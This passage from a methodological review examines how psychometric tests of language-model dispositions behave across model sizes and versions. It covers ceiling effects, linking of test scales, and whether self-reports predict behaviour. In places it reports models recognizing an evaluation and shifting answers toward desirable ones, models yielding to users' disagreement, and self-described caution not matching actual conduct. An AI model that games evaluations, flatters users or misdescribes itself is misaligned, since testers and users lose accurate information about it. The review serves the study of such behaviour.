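Some of the improvement with size may also be a ceiling effect, as Tosato and colleagues acknowledge. Larger models gave more extreme answers, scoring higher on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and lower on neuroticism and the dark traits. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation can be as high as 2.0 when answers average 3, but no higher than 0.62 when they average 4.9. A model that almost always picks the top of the scale looks stable because its answers have little room to vary.

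Keeping the conversation history made answers more variable in the 19 models below 50 billion parameters and less variable in the four larger ones, with p < 0.001 in both groups. A signed-rank test on four models cannot give a p-value below 0.125, so the test must have treated something more numerous than models as its observations, probably questions. The result is good evidence about those four models, all from the Llama and Qwen families, but weak evidence about large models in general.

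Unequal noise does not change average scores but distorts correlations, so some psychometricians add a fourth level of invariance, equal residual variances. Suppose trait scores have a true variance of 0.09 at every size, with an error variance of 0.09 in small models and 0.01 in large ones. Reliability is then 0.50 in small models and 0.90 in large ones. If the trait correlates at 0.60 with some behaviour at both sizes, the observed correlations will be 0.42 and 0.57, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that scores become more meaningful as models grow.

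### Direct tests among models

No published study seems to have tested whether a measure of a disposition is invariant across model sizes or versions. The closest studies compare model families on capabilities, or the same models in different languages.

Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five capability benchmarks. They first predicted how well each model would do on each item, using many dimensions of ability but no information about families. They then measured how far each family deviated from these predictions and kept the half of the items with the smallest deviations. They chose the items using models from half of the owners and ranked the models from the other half, so that the selection would not favor the models being ranked.

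Overall rankings hardly changed. The table shows what happened to pairs of models from different families whose full scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Pairs that swapped order on the low-DIF items | Pairs that swapped on random items |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

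On MMLU-Pro, the low-DIF items put closely matched models in nearly arbitrary order relative to the full test, since random ordering would swap 50% of the pairs. Differences between model families don't explain all of the reordering, because close pairs within one family also swapped about 10 percentage points more often on low-DIF items than on random items in the four affected benchmarks. No family gained consistently from the change of items, and Zheng and Yang warn that their adjustment may not have removed every difference in ability.

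For dispositions, this matters mostly when models' scores are close. Where most models score near the maximum, as on one of the safety benchmarks that Spagliardi and colleagues analysed, many pairs of models are nearly tied. DIF of the same size could reorder many of these pairs, although nobody has measured whether it exists there.

Contreras repeated the factor analysis with one developer's models left out each time. In 13 of 17 repetitions, every factor had a congruence of at least 0.90 with the original. The lowest congruence was 0.611, for verbosity when OpenAI's four models were left out. This shows that most of the structure doesn't depend on any single developer, although verbosity depends partly on OpenAI's models. It doesn't show that the structure is the same within each developer's models, since four models are far too few for a factor analysis. The evidence on size is less reassuring.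 *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* found stronger correlations between subscales in larger models, which suggests that the loadings differ with model size.

Studies of translated tests show which item parameters are likely to be fragile. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about a hundred models the same questions in up to 11 languages and fitted item parameters separately for each language. They measured agreement between languages with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the items fall in the same order in every language and near 0 if the orders are unrelated. On mathematics problems, W was 0.54 for difficulty but only 0.19 for discrimination. Using discrimination also made item selection worse. On MMLU, items chosen by difficulty alone reproduced the full ranking of held-out models with a correlation of 0.93, compared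 with 0.83 for items chosen by both difficulty and discrimination.

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies DIF statistics to safety prompts, which come closer to measuring a disposition. Its rankings of items by DIF correlated at only 0.36 and 0.24 with those from two other standard methods. One of these methods gave no value for about 32% of item-language pairs. That method's usual three-level classification put nearly everything in the worst class, because psychometricians had set the thresholds for the small differences typical of human groups. Differences between a one-billion-parameter model and one with hundreds of billions could easily be large enough to cause the same problem.

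Having too few models also makes invariance hard to test. Suppose that, among equally cautious models, small ones refuse a certain request 50% of the time and large ones 70%. With 30 models in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 12 percentage points, so a tester would usually miss the difference. Detecting it in 80% of studies would take about 93 independent models per group. The 192 models of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues would barely be enough to compare two groups on one item if they were independent, but many are related.

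### What changes between versions

A new version of a model may have seen the test. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* examined 21 models' knowledge of four widely used inventories. The study removed a keyword from each item and asked for the missing word, asked which trait each item measures, and set target scores for the models to hit. Results for two generations of OpenAI models show the change:

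| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing keywords supplied | 30% | 35% | 45% | 33% | 50% | 79% |
| Accuracy in naming the trait (F1, maximum 1) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Average distance from the target score | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

GPT-4.1 nano did little better than a model that ignored the target and always answered 3, which would miss by an average of 1.33 on a five-point scale. All three GPT-5 models nearly always hit the target. But newer or larger models did not always do better. Claude 4.5 Sonnet missed by more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.45 against 0.29), and the larger of two Llama 3.1 models did worse than the smaller.

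"Contamination" may be too narrow a term for these results. The models were poor at reproducing items word for word, and anyone who understands extraversion can tell that "is talkative" measures it without having seen the inventory. For invariance, it matters little whether the knowledge comes from memory or understanding, because either way one version could interpret a sentence as a plain description and the next as a test item with a known scoring rule. The study did not examine whether models use this knowledge when nobody gives them a target.

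Balanced keying can't remove socially desirable responding. If two versions of a model are equally agreeable but only the newer one recognizes the inventory and shifts its answers towards the desirable end, even a perfectly balanced scale will show a rise in agreeableness. Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that their models, too, may have adjusted their answers because they recognized an evaluation. The kinder profiles they found in larger models could therefore reflect either a real difference in disposition or a greater tendency to recognize the test and adjust to it.

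Post-training can also change how a version responds to particular items. Sühr and colleagues make this argument about MMLU, which has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model on legal questions would raise its average score without raising its general ability. Similarly, a developer who trains a model to refuse requests about explosives will raise its score on a caution test full of such requests, even if the model handles fraud and medical advice as before. Zierahn and colleagues compared base with tuned models and found a broader change of this kind, a shift towards desirable answers.

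Tosato and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering made their answers to the same question more variable in several model families, including Claude. A version that reasons by default may therefore differ in measurement error from a predecessor that did not.

Finally, once nearly every model refuses a request, that request provides almost no information about how the models differ. Replacing such requests can help, but the old and new model versions will then have been tested on different items, which makes their scores harder to compare.

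### How testers link two scales

A school examination needs new questions each year, but its scores should still mean the same thing. Testers have long solved this by *linking*, which uses items or respondents that two tests have in common to convert one scale into the other.

*Anchor items* appear in both tests. Suppose a researcher fits a caution test to last year's models and a revised test to this year's, setting the average θ to 0 each time. Three requests appear in both:

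| Anchor request | Difficulty on the old scale | Difficulty on the new scale | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If the requests themselves haven't changed, the zero of the new scale must lie one unit higher. A new model at 0.5 therefore has a θ of 1.5 on the old scale, and this year's models are on average one unit more cautious. (If the difficulties were also more or less spread out on the new scale, the researcher would have to rescale the unit too.)

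Now suppose a developer trained this year's models specifically to refuse request C, and its new difficulty is −0.5 instead of 1. The differences are then 1, 1 and 2.5, and their mean of 1.5 overstates the rise in caution by half. The researcher could notice that C's difference is larger than the others and remove it from the anchors. But if the training had also lowered the difficulty of A and B by the same amount, all three differences would be 2.5, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error. DIF analysis finds items that behave differently from the rest of the test, so it can't detect a change that affects every item equally. For the same reason, it would miss the bias in the false trend on an all-forward scale.

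The alternative is *common respondents*, who take both tests. If an old model scores 0.6 on the old scale and −0.4 on the new one, the conversion is again one unit. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) used language models this way to link separately fitted parts of large benchmarks. It points out that models can answer every item, which people can rarely do. A stored copy of a model's weights also doesn't change, so a researcher can give a new test to exactly the same respondent years later. The provider of a hosted model, however, may have changed or withdrawn it by then.

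Common respondents, here frozen older models, fix the new items' places on the scale for old models, but they don't show that the items work the same way for new ones. Old models may refuse a request only when they are very cautious, while new models may refuse the same request because of a specific training example. A tester would therefore need both frozen models to keep the scale in place and a check for differential item functioning (DIF) to see whether new models fit on it.

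Under the one-parameter statistical model, the comparison between two respondents does not depend on which items the tester uses, a property called *specific objectivity*. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared this model with richer ones on its anchor items. The richer models fitted the available answers better in three of four categories but predicted hidden answers worse. This result and the unstable discriminations that Dhar and colleagues found favour the one-parameter model for linking, at least with the present number of language models.

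### Whether linking transfers to dispositions

For capabilities, linking already works on a large scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. This is the two-parameter model with whole benchmarks in place of items. The data contained 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Two models can be compared without a benchmark in common as long as other models connect their benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

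On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83% and 93% on WinoGrande. The capability estimates also accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of models' time horizons, a measure from outside the benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate.

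Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number can't describe all capabilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that requires understanding images. The method uses average scores, so it can't detect DIF in single questions, and splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight. Still, the single number predicted scores on most of the larger benchmarks fairly well.

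The mathematics would work equally well for a disposition, but dispositions lack two of the conditions that make the capability scale convincing. Scores on capability benchmarks mostly rise together, whereas opposite tendencies raise scores on some safety benchmarks, so a tester would need several linked benchmarks for each disposition. The formula also requires scores to rise with the trait, which fails for items where the best score corresponds to a limited range of the trait.

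The other missing condition is an independent check. Ho and colleagues could compare their ranking with experts' impressions and with time horizons, but there is no comparable agreed ordering of models by caution or sycophancy. There is also no steady trend to rely on, since a developer can deliberately make the next version less cautious. If a linked caution scale showed a sudden drop, it would be hard to tell whether the models had changed or the link was faulty.

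### What a scaling curve would have to show first

To separate the effect of computing power on the capability scale from that of improvements in method, Ho and colleagues estimated it within model families whose members share a training recipe. Ten times as much computing power raised estimated capability by about 0.41 units in the first Llama family, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in Llama 3.1. A scaling curve for a disposition needs the same design, because a chart of unrelated models mixes the effect of size with the effects of release date, training data and post-training. Base and tuned models would need separate curves.

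Within each family, the trend would have to hold across different items. Forward- and reverse-keyed items should give the same slope once the tester has flipped the scores of the latter, and so should choices presented with the options in either order. If one set falls by 0.8 and the other rises by 0.8, as in the example with constant θ, the curve shows response bias. New items that no model can have seen in training should also give the same slope as the published ones. A difference would point to contamination or to training on particular requests.

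To plot a disposition against model size, researchers would have to show that the items measure the same trait at every size. They could start by linking neighbouring sizes in a chain, since a model with 8 billion parameters is more likely to overlap in trait level (θ) with one of 14 billion than with one of 400 billion. Each link adds error, which the curve's confidence interval would have to include. A single model family has too few models to serve as respondents, but researchers could pool many families if the analysis accounts for similarities between related models. They would also need evidence from outside the test, because the anchor items, which are assumed to work the same way at every size, can all shift together without the test detecting it. One source of such evidence is a training change known to alter the disposition by a similar amount at every size.

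Loss curves gained acceptance by predicting the loss of models not yet trained. To test a curve of θ against model size in the same way, a developer would fit it on smaller models, publish a predicted θ with its margin of error for the next size, and then test that model with items not used in the fit. Until a curve passes such a test, a developer can still plot the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests against model size. That plot requires no assumption about a latent trait, but it supports conclusions only about those requests.

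## Whether trait scores predict what a model does

A score could be repeatable, free of response bias and comparable across model sizes, and still fail to predict how a model behaves outside the test. *Criterion validity* is how well a score predicts a separate measurement of behaviour, which psychometricians call the *criterion*. For a self-report test of caution, the criterion might be the share of borderline requests that a model refuses, or human readers' ratings of how cautious its replies are. The usual statistic is the correlation between score and criterion across respondents.

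### How noise limits a correlation

Noise in either measurement weakens this correlation. If the errors in the score X and the criterion Y are independent, they add to the variance of both but not to their covariance, so

$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\,\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$$

Here r_XY is the observed correlation, r_XX and r_YY are the two reliabilities, and the remaining term is the correlation between the true scores. The true-score correlation can't exceed 1, so r_XY can't exceed the square root of the product of the reliabilities. Psychometricians call this weakening of the observed correlation *attenuation*.

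Suppose a caution inventory has a reliability of 0.90 and the behavioural ratings have a reliability of 0.40. The ceiling on their observed correlation is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60. If the observed correlation is 0.30, the estimated correlation between the true scores is 0.30/0.60 = 0.50.

Correcting a correlation for measurement noise doesn't make the estimate more certain. With 25 models, an observed correlation of 0.30 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.11 to 0.62. Dividing by 0.60 to make the correction widens the interval to between −0.18 and 1.04, even though a correlation can't exceed 1.

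### What tests predict about people

In people, a broad personality trait rarely correlates above 0.20 with a specific behaviour, according to the research that *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* cites. A stated intention to do a particular thing correlates at about 0.47 with doing it. One way to picture these numbers is to take two respondents and bet that the one with the higher score will also show more of the behaviour. If both measures follow bell curves, the bet wins with probability

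$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin(r)$$

which is 56% for a correlation of 0.20 and 66% for 0.47, where guessing gives 50%.

Broad traits predict the total of many behaviours better than they predict a single behaviour. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.20 with each of ten behaviours, and the behaviours correlate at 0.10 with one another. The trait's correlation with their total is 10 × 0.20/√(10 + 90 × 0.10) = 0.46. So a weak correlation with one task doesn't rule out a broad trait, although it does mean the score predicts that task poorly.

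### Big Five scores and behavioural tasks

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave a Big Five inventory and a self-control questionnaire to 12 instruction-tuned models, up to the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In separate conversations, the models did tasks adapted from psychology. They decided how many of 32 cards to turn over when some cards carried penalties, and matched names from different social groups with good or bad attributes. They answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. They also answered moral dilemmas, then answered again after a user disagreed.

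About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those had the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Across all associations, the share with the human direction was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen's confidence interval excluded 50%. With twelve models, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one interval would lie entirely above 50% by luck.

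Han and colleagues then told the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose strongly, but the models gave in to users about as often as before. A prompt for self-control likewise changed the questionnaire scores but left risk-taking in the card game much the same.

The design made a positive result hard to get. Han and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model for each language model, so the variation came from 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repeated run. These changes may barely alter a model's dispositions, which would leave little for a questionnaire to predict. Using the Big Five also left open whether self-reports are uninformative in general or these questions are too broad and too specific to humans.

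### Narrower tests and more realistic tasks

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) used human tests with a narrower subject and tasks closer to what users ask for. They tested 17 models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could compare test scores with behaviour for 16 of them.

| Human test | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory | Gender-stereotyped words in reference letters for men and women |
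| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale | Whether white users got recommendations for better-off neighbourhoods than Black users did |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | Whether advice on everyday dilemmas upheld a value such as care or authority |

Scores on the tests correlated with one another roughly as they do in people. Sexism and racism scores correlated at 0.47, respect for authority and benevolent sexism at 0.43, and concern for fairness and hostile sexism at −0.37. Jung and colleagues count this as convergent validity. But with 17 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant on the usual two-sided test, so none of the three is firmly established. Also, a model trained to reject offensive statements would score low on both sexism and racism, however it behaves in other settings.

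The scores did not predict behaviour. Their correlations with the tasks were at best weakly positive, and were negative for sexism and racism. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and generosity. Larger models within a family tended to score lower on the racism test but recommend neighbourhoods more unequally.

A negative correlation could mislead a tester, because models that behave worse would tend to get better scores. Sixteen models are too few to be sure the correlation is real, since an observed correlation of −0.3 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from −0.69 to 0.23. The racism result may also partly reflect capability, because a larger model may know more about who lives in which neighbourhood, which would let it differentiate more between users.

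Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The response format may also help explain why the scores failed to predict behaviour. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept the same answer on only 19% of the sexism items, and Llama 3.1 8B on 28% of the racism items, so the scores partly reflected the models' reaction to the scale.

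### Items written for chatbots

Contreras replaced the human vocabulary with items about chatbots' habits, such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for." Models answered 240 of the 300 items on a five-point scale and, for the other 60, chose among four replies to a scenario. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each item 30 times.

A factor analysis kept 100 of the rating items and grouped them into five factors. The internal checks gave very good results. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, the loadings from the first 15 runs matched those from the last 15 with a congruence of at least 0.957, and scores from the two halves correlated at 0.965 or more. The confirmatory fit was poor (the better of two models had a CFI of 0.65), so the case for the five factors depends on their recurrence across the two halves.

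For the criterion, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four per factor, and collected five replies to each from every model, or 2,500 in total. A group of 151 people made 906 ratings of 300 of these replies. Three language models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the full set between them, but none judged replies from its own provider's models. The people and the model judges used the same five statements, one per factor.

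| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and judges | People and judges | Ceiling for self-report and people | Self-report and people, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts, engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.55 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness (refuses, shows caution) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 | 0.78 | −0.18 |
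| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 | | |

People and judges agreed fairly well about how the models behave, with a mean correlation of 0.51. The models' self-descriptions had almost no relation to people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.09. At that correlation, if one of two respondents scores higher on one measure, a bet that it also scores higher on the other would win 53% of the time.

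Noise is least likely to explain the result for guardedness, because its human ratings were the most reliable (0.62). Claude Opus 4.6's self-reports placed it two standard deviations below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reports placed it a little below average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations above.

The correction for attenuation doesn't settle the other cases as firmly as Contreras suggests. The interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47, and dividing by the ceiling of 0.70 widens it to between −0.47 and 0.67, so a strong true correlation is still possible. The average over the five factors is more precise, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

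Even the guardedness result is limited, because the human ratings covered all 20 requests and most of those gave a model little reason to be cautious. On the four requests written for guardedness, self-report and ratings correlated at 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. Each model had only six to nine ratings on those requests, and Contreras rightly treats the correlation as a hypothesis. It is still a reason to test self-reported caution again with many more requests that call for caution.

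Keying also affected these results. An earlier version of the analysis did not reverse the scores of some items that count against each factor, and it showed a positive correlation for guardedness that disappeared when the error was corrected.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 is 71% of the ceiling, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.70) includes zero. A second analysis computed the correlation separately for each of the 20 requests and found an average of 0.22 (p = 0.008). But self-reported verbosity didn't predict how many words a model wrote (r = 0.12). It was more closely related to how often a model offered to do something further (r = 0.35), so the self-report may reflect unrequested additions more than length.

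The study also found that scores from the rating items and the scenario items correlated at −0.07 on average, even though both covered the same habits, so the two kinds of self-report ranked the models in unrelated orders. Because the models' self-descriptions depend on the question format, the results don't show that models have one consistent self-description that differs from their behaviour.

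### Why agreement with model judges can mislead

Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's ratings, so a tester who checked the questionnaire only against model judges would have concluded that it works.

Some of this difference arises because the human ratings are noisier. Correcting for noise raises the correlation from 0.18 to 0.26, which still leaves a gap. The difference between the two observed correlations is significant (p = 0.04), but it would not be after correcting for testing five factors.

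Contreras also asked whether one shared quality could explain all three measures. If self-reports, people and judges reflect it with loadings a, c and b, the correlation between self-reports and people is ac. The other two correlations are ab and bc. Their product, ab²c, can't be larger than ac because b² is at most 1. The correlation between self-reports and people should therefore be at least 0.53 × 0.59 = 0.31. The observed correlation is 0.18, but with 25 models, chance could explain the difference.

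The agreement between self-reports and judges rose to 0.67 after adjustment for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so it did not depend on these surface features. Contreras suspects that similar training has given models a common idea of how a helpful assistant sounds, which they apply both when describing themselves and when judging others. The judges' bias was easier to identify on verbosity, where their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

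### Questions about one particular behaviour

The other explanation for the early failures was that the questions were too broad. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, a 2026 follow-up by most of the team behind *The Personality Illusion*, tested this on 11 models, up to the generation of Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. It used the *theory of planned behaviour*, which holds that people act on their intentions, and that these depend on their attitude to the act, the social pressure they feel and their sense of control. A Big Five item might cover caution in general, but the matching item here was "When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully."

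Each model rated two policies per task, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, under 27 combinations of settings, giving 54 observations per model and task. The researchers correlated these ratings with how well the model's behaviour fitted each policy.

When models completed the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation, the mean correlation between the two was 0.40 across the three tasks on risk, sycophancy and honesty, with honesty measured by how a model states and revises its confidence. This is close to the correlation between intentions and behavior in humans. The best Big Five correlations on these tasks were 0.06 to 0.07. Of 88 Big Five correlations, three were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

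Self-reports can match behaviour more easily when the questionnaire and task share a conversation, because the model can see its earlier answers. The researchers repeated the test with the questionnaire and task in separate conversations, keeping the settings the same. The last two columns of the table show the correlations between the two arrangements, first for self-reports and then for behaviour.

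| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Consistency of self-reports | Consistency of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy the link disappeared. The models still described themselves in much the same way but behaved differently. After answering questions about independent judgment, several models almost never gave in to the user. Without those questions in view, the same models gave in 75% to 100% of the time. The questionnaire had worked as an instruction, so the −0.02 means that behaviour after the questionnaire doesn't predict behaviour without it. It doesn't mean that sycophancy is random in ordinary conversations.

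For honesty, most of the correlation between trait scores and behavior remained in separate conversations, but it came from a few models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86, 0.95 and 0.97, while seven of the others were at 0.15 or below. With the study's averaging method, those three would give a mean of 0.44 even if all the others were at zero.

The negative correlation for implicit bias may result from the study's design. The researchers interpret it as a paradox in which models with stronger stated intentions to avoid stereotypes produce more of them. But suppose a model always makes stereotyped associations, and reports that it intends to avoid bias and doesn't intend to follow quick intuition. Its behaviour fits the policy of avoiding bias badly and the policy of following intuition well. Intention and fit then correlate negatively across the two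 policies, although neither the model's intentions nor its behaviour changed. This is still a real mismatch between statement and conduct, but it should be counted once per model rather than treated as 54 observations of a trade-off.

A robustness check supports the same conclusion. For each setting, the researchers subtracted the rating of one policy from the rating of its opposite, did the same for behaviour, and correlated the differences. In the shared conversation, the correlation for implicit bias changed from −0.59 to +0.16. For the card game it rose from 0.22 to 0.46, so a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain it. For sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to −0.02, which makes even the favourable result for that task fragile. The check doesn't suit the honesty task, because its two policies aren't opposites.

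When the models were given personas, their self-reports became more consistent between conversations in three quarters of the combinations of model and task. But if a model's self-reports had failed to predict its behaviour before, they still failed to with a persona. The honesty correlation fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

The 0.40 here describes changes within one model as its settings and the policy vary, while the 0.09 from Contreras describes differences between models, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. When the researchers compared their 11 models, only one of seven relations between specific questions and behaviour was significant, a weak one for the card game. Specific questions may track what a model is about to do in a conversation without showing which of two models does it more.

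### When to ask and when to sample behaviour

The evidence that self-reports predict behaviour is strongest when the question names the behaviour and the behaviour follows in the same conversation. For instance, an operator could ask an agent how it intends to handle a risky step just before it takes the step. The question has to stay in the deployed system, though, because removing it may change the behaviour. If a tester asks a model about sycophancy before measuring it, a low score may not apply to users whose conversations don't include the question.

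A self-report can be used to predict a behaviour in later conversations only after it has been checked against that behaviour in separate conversations, with models like the ones being assessed. A developer with dozens of internal versions could run both the questionnaire and the behavioural test on some of them, then use the questionnaire to screen the rest if the two agree. The check has to cover individual models because an average can hide large differences between them. In the honesty results, the average was 0.53, but self-report worked very well for three models and hardly worked for seven.

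In all other cases the tester has to sample behaviour. That includes most comparisons between models, and any claim that a model is safe because it describes itself as cautious or unbiased. The number of samples depends on the reliability required. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability after multiplying the number of observations by k:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

In Contreras's data, a typical model had 37 human ratings, which gave a reliability of 0.62 for guardedness and 0.31 for verbosity. Reaching 0.80 would take about 90 ratings per model for guardedness and 330 for verbosity, assuming the new ratings cover new replies and requests in the same proportions. Model judges would be cheaper, but a tester should first compare their ratings with human ratings of the same replies.

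Behavioural tests also need validation, since a preference for one option label can be mistaken for risk-seeking. One check is to predict success on new tasks, though annotations of demand intervals have so far improved those predictions only slightly. With open models, researchers can also change a suspected trait by altering the model's internal features. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did this in a model with 8 billion parameters. Strengthening one feature linked to neuroticism raised the share of neurotic choices in written scenarios from 21% to 44%, and reversing it lowered the share to 10%.
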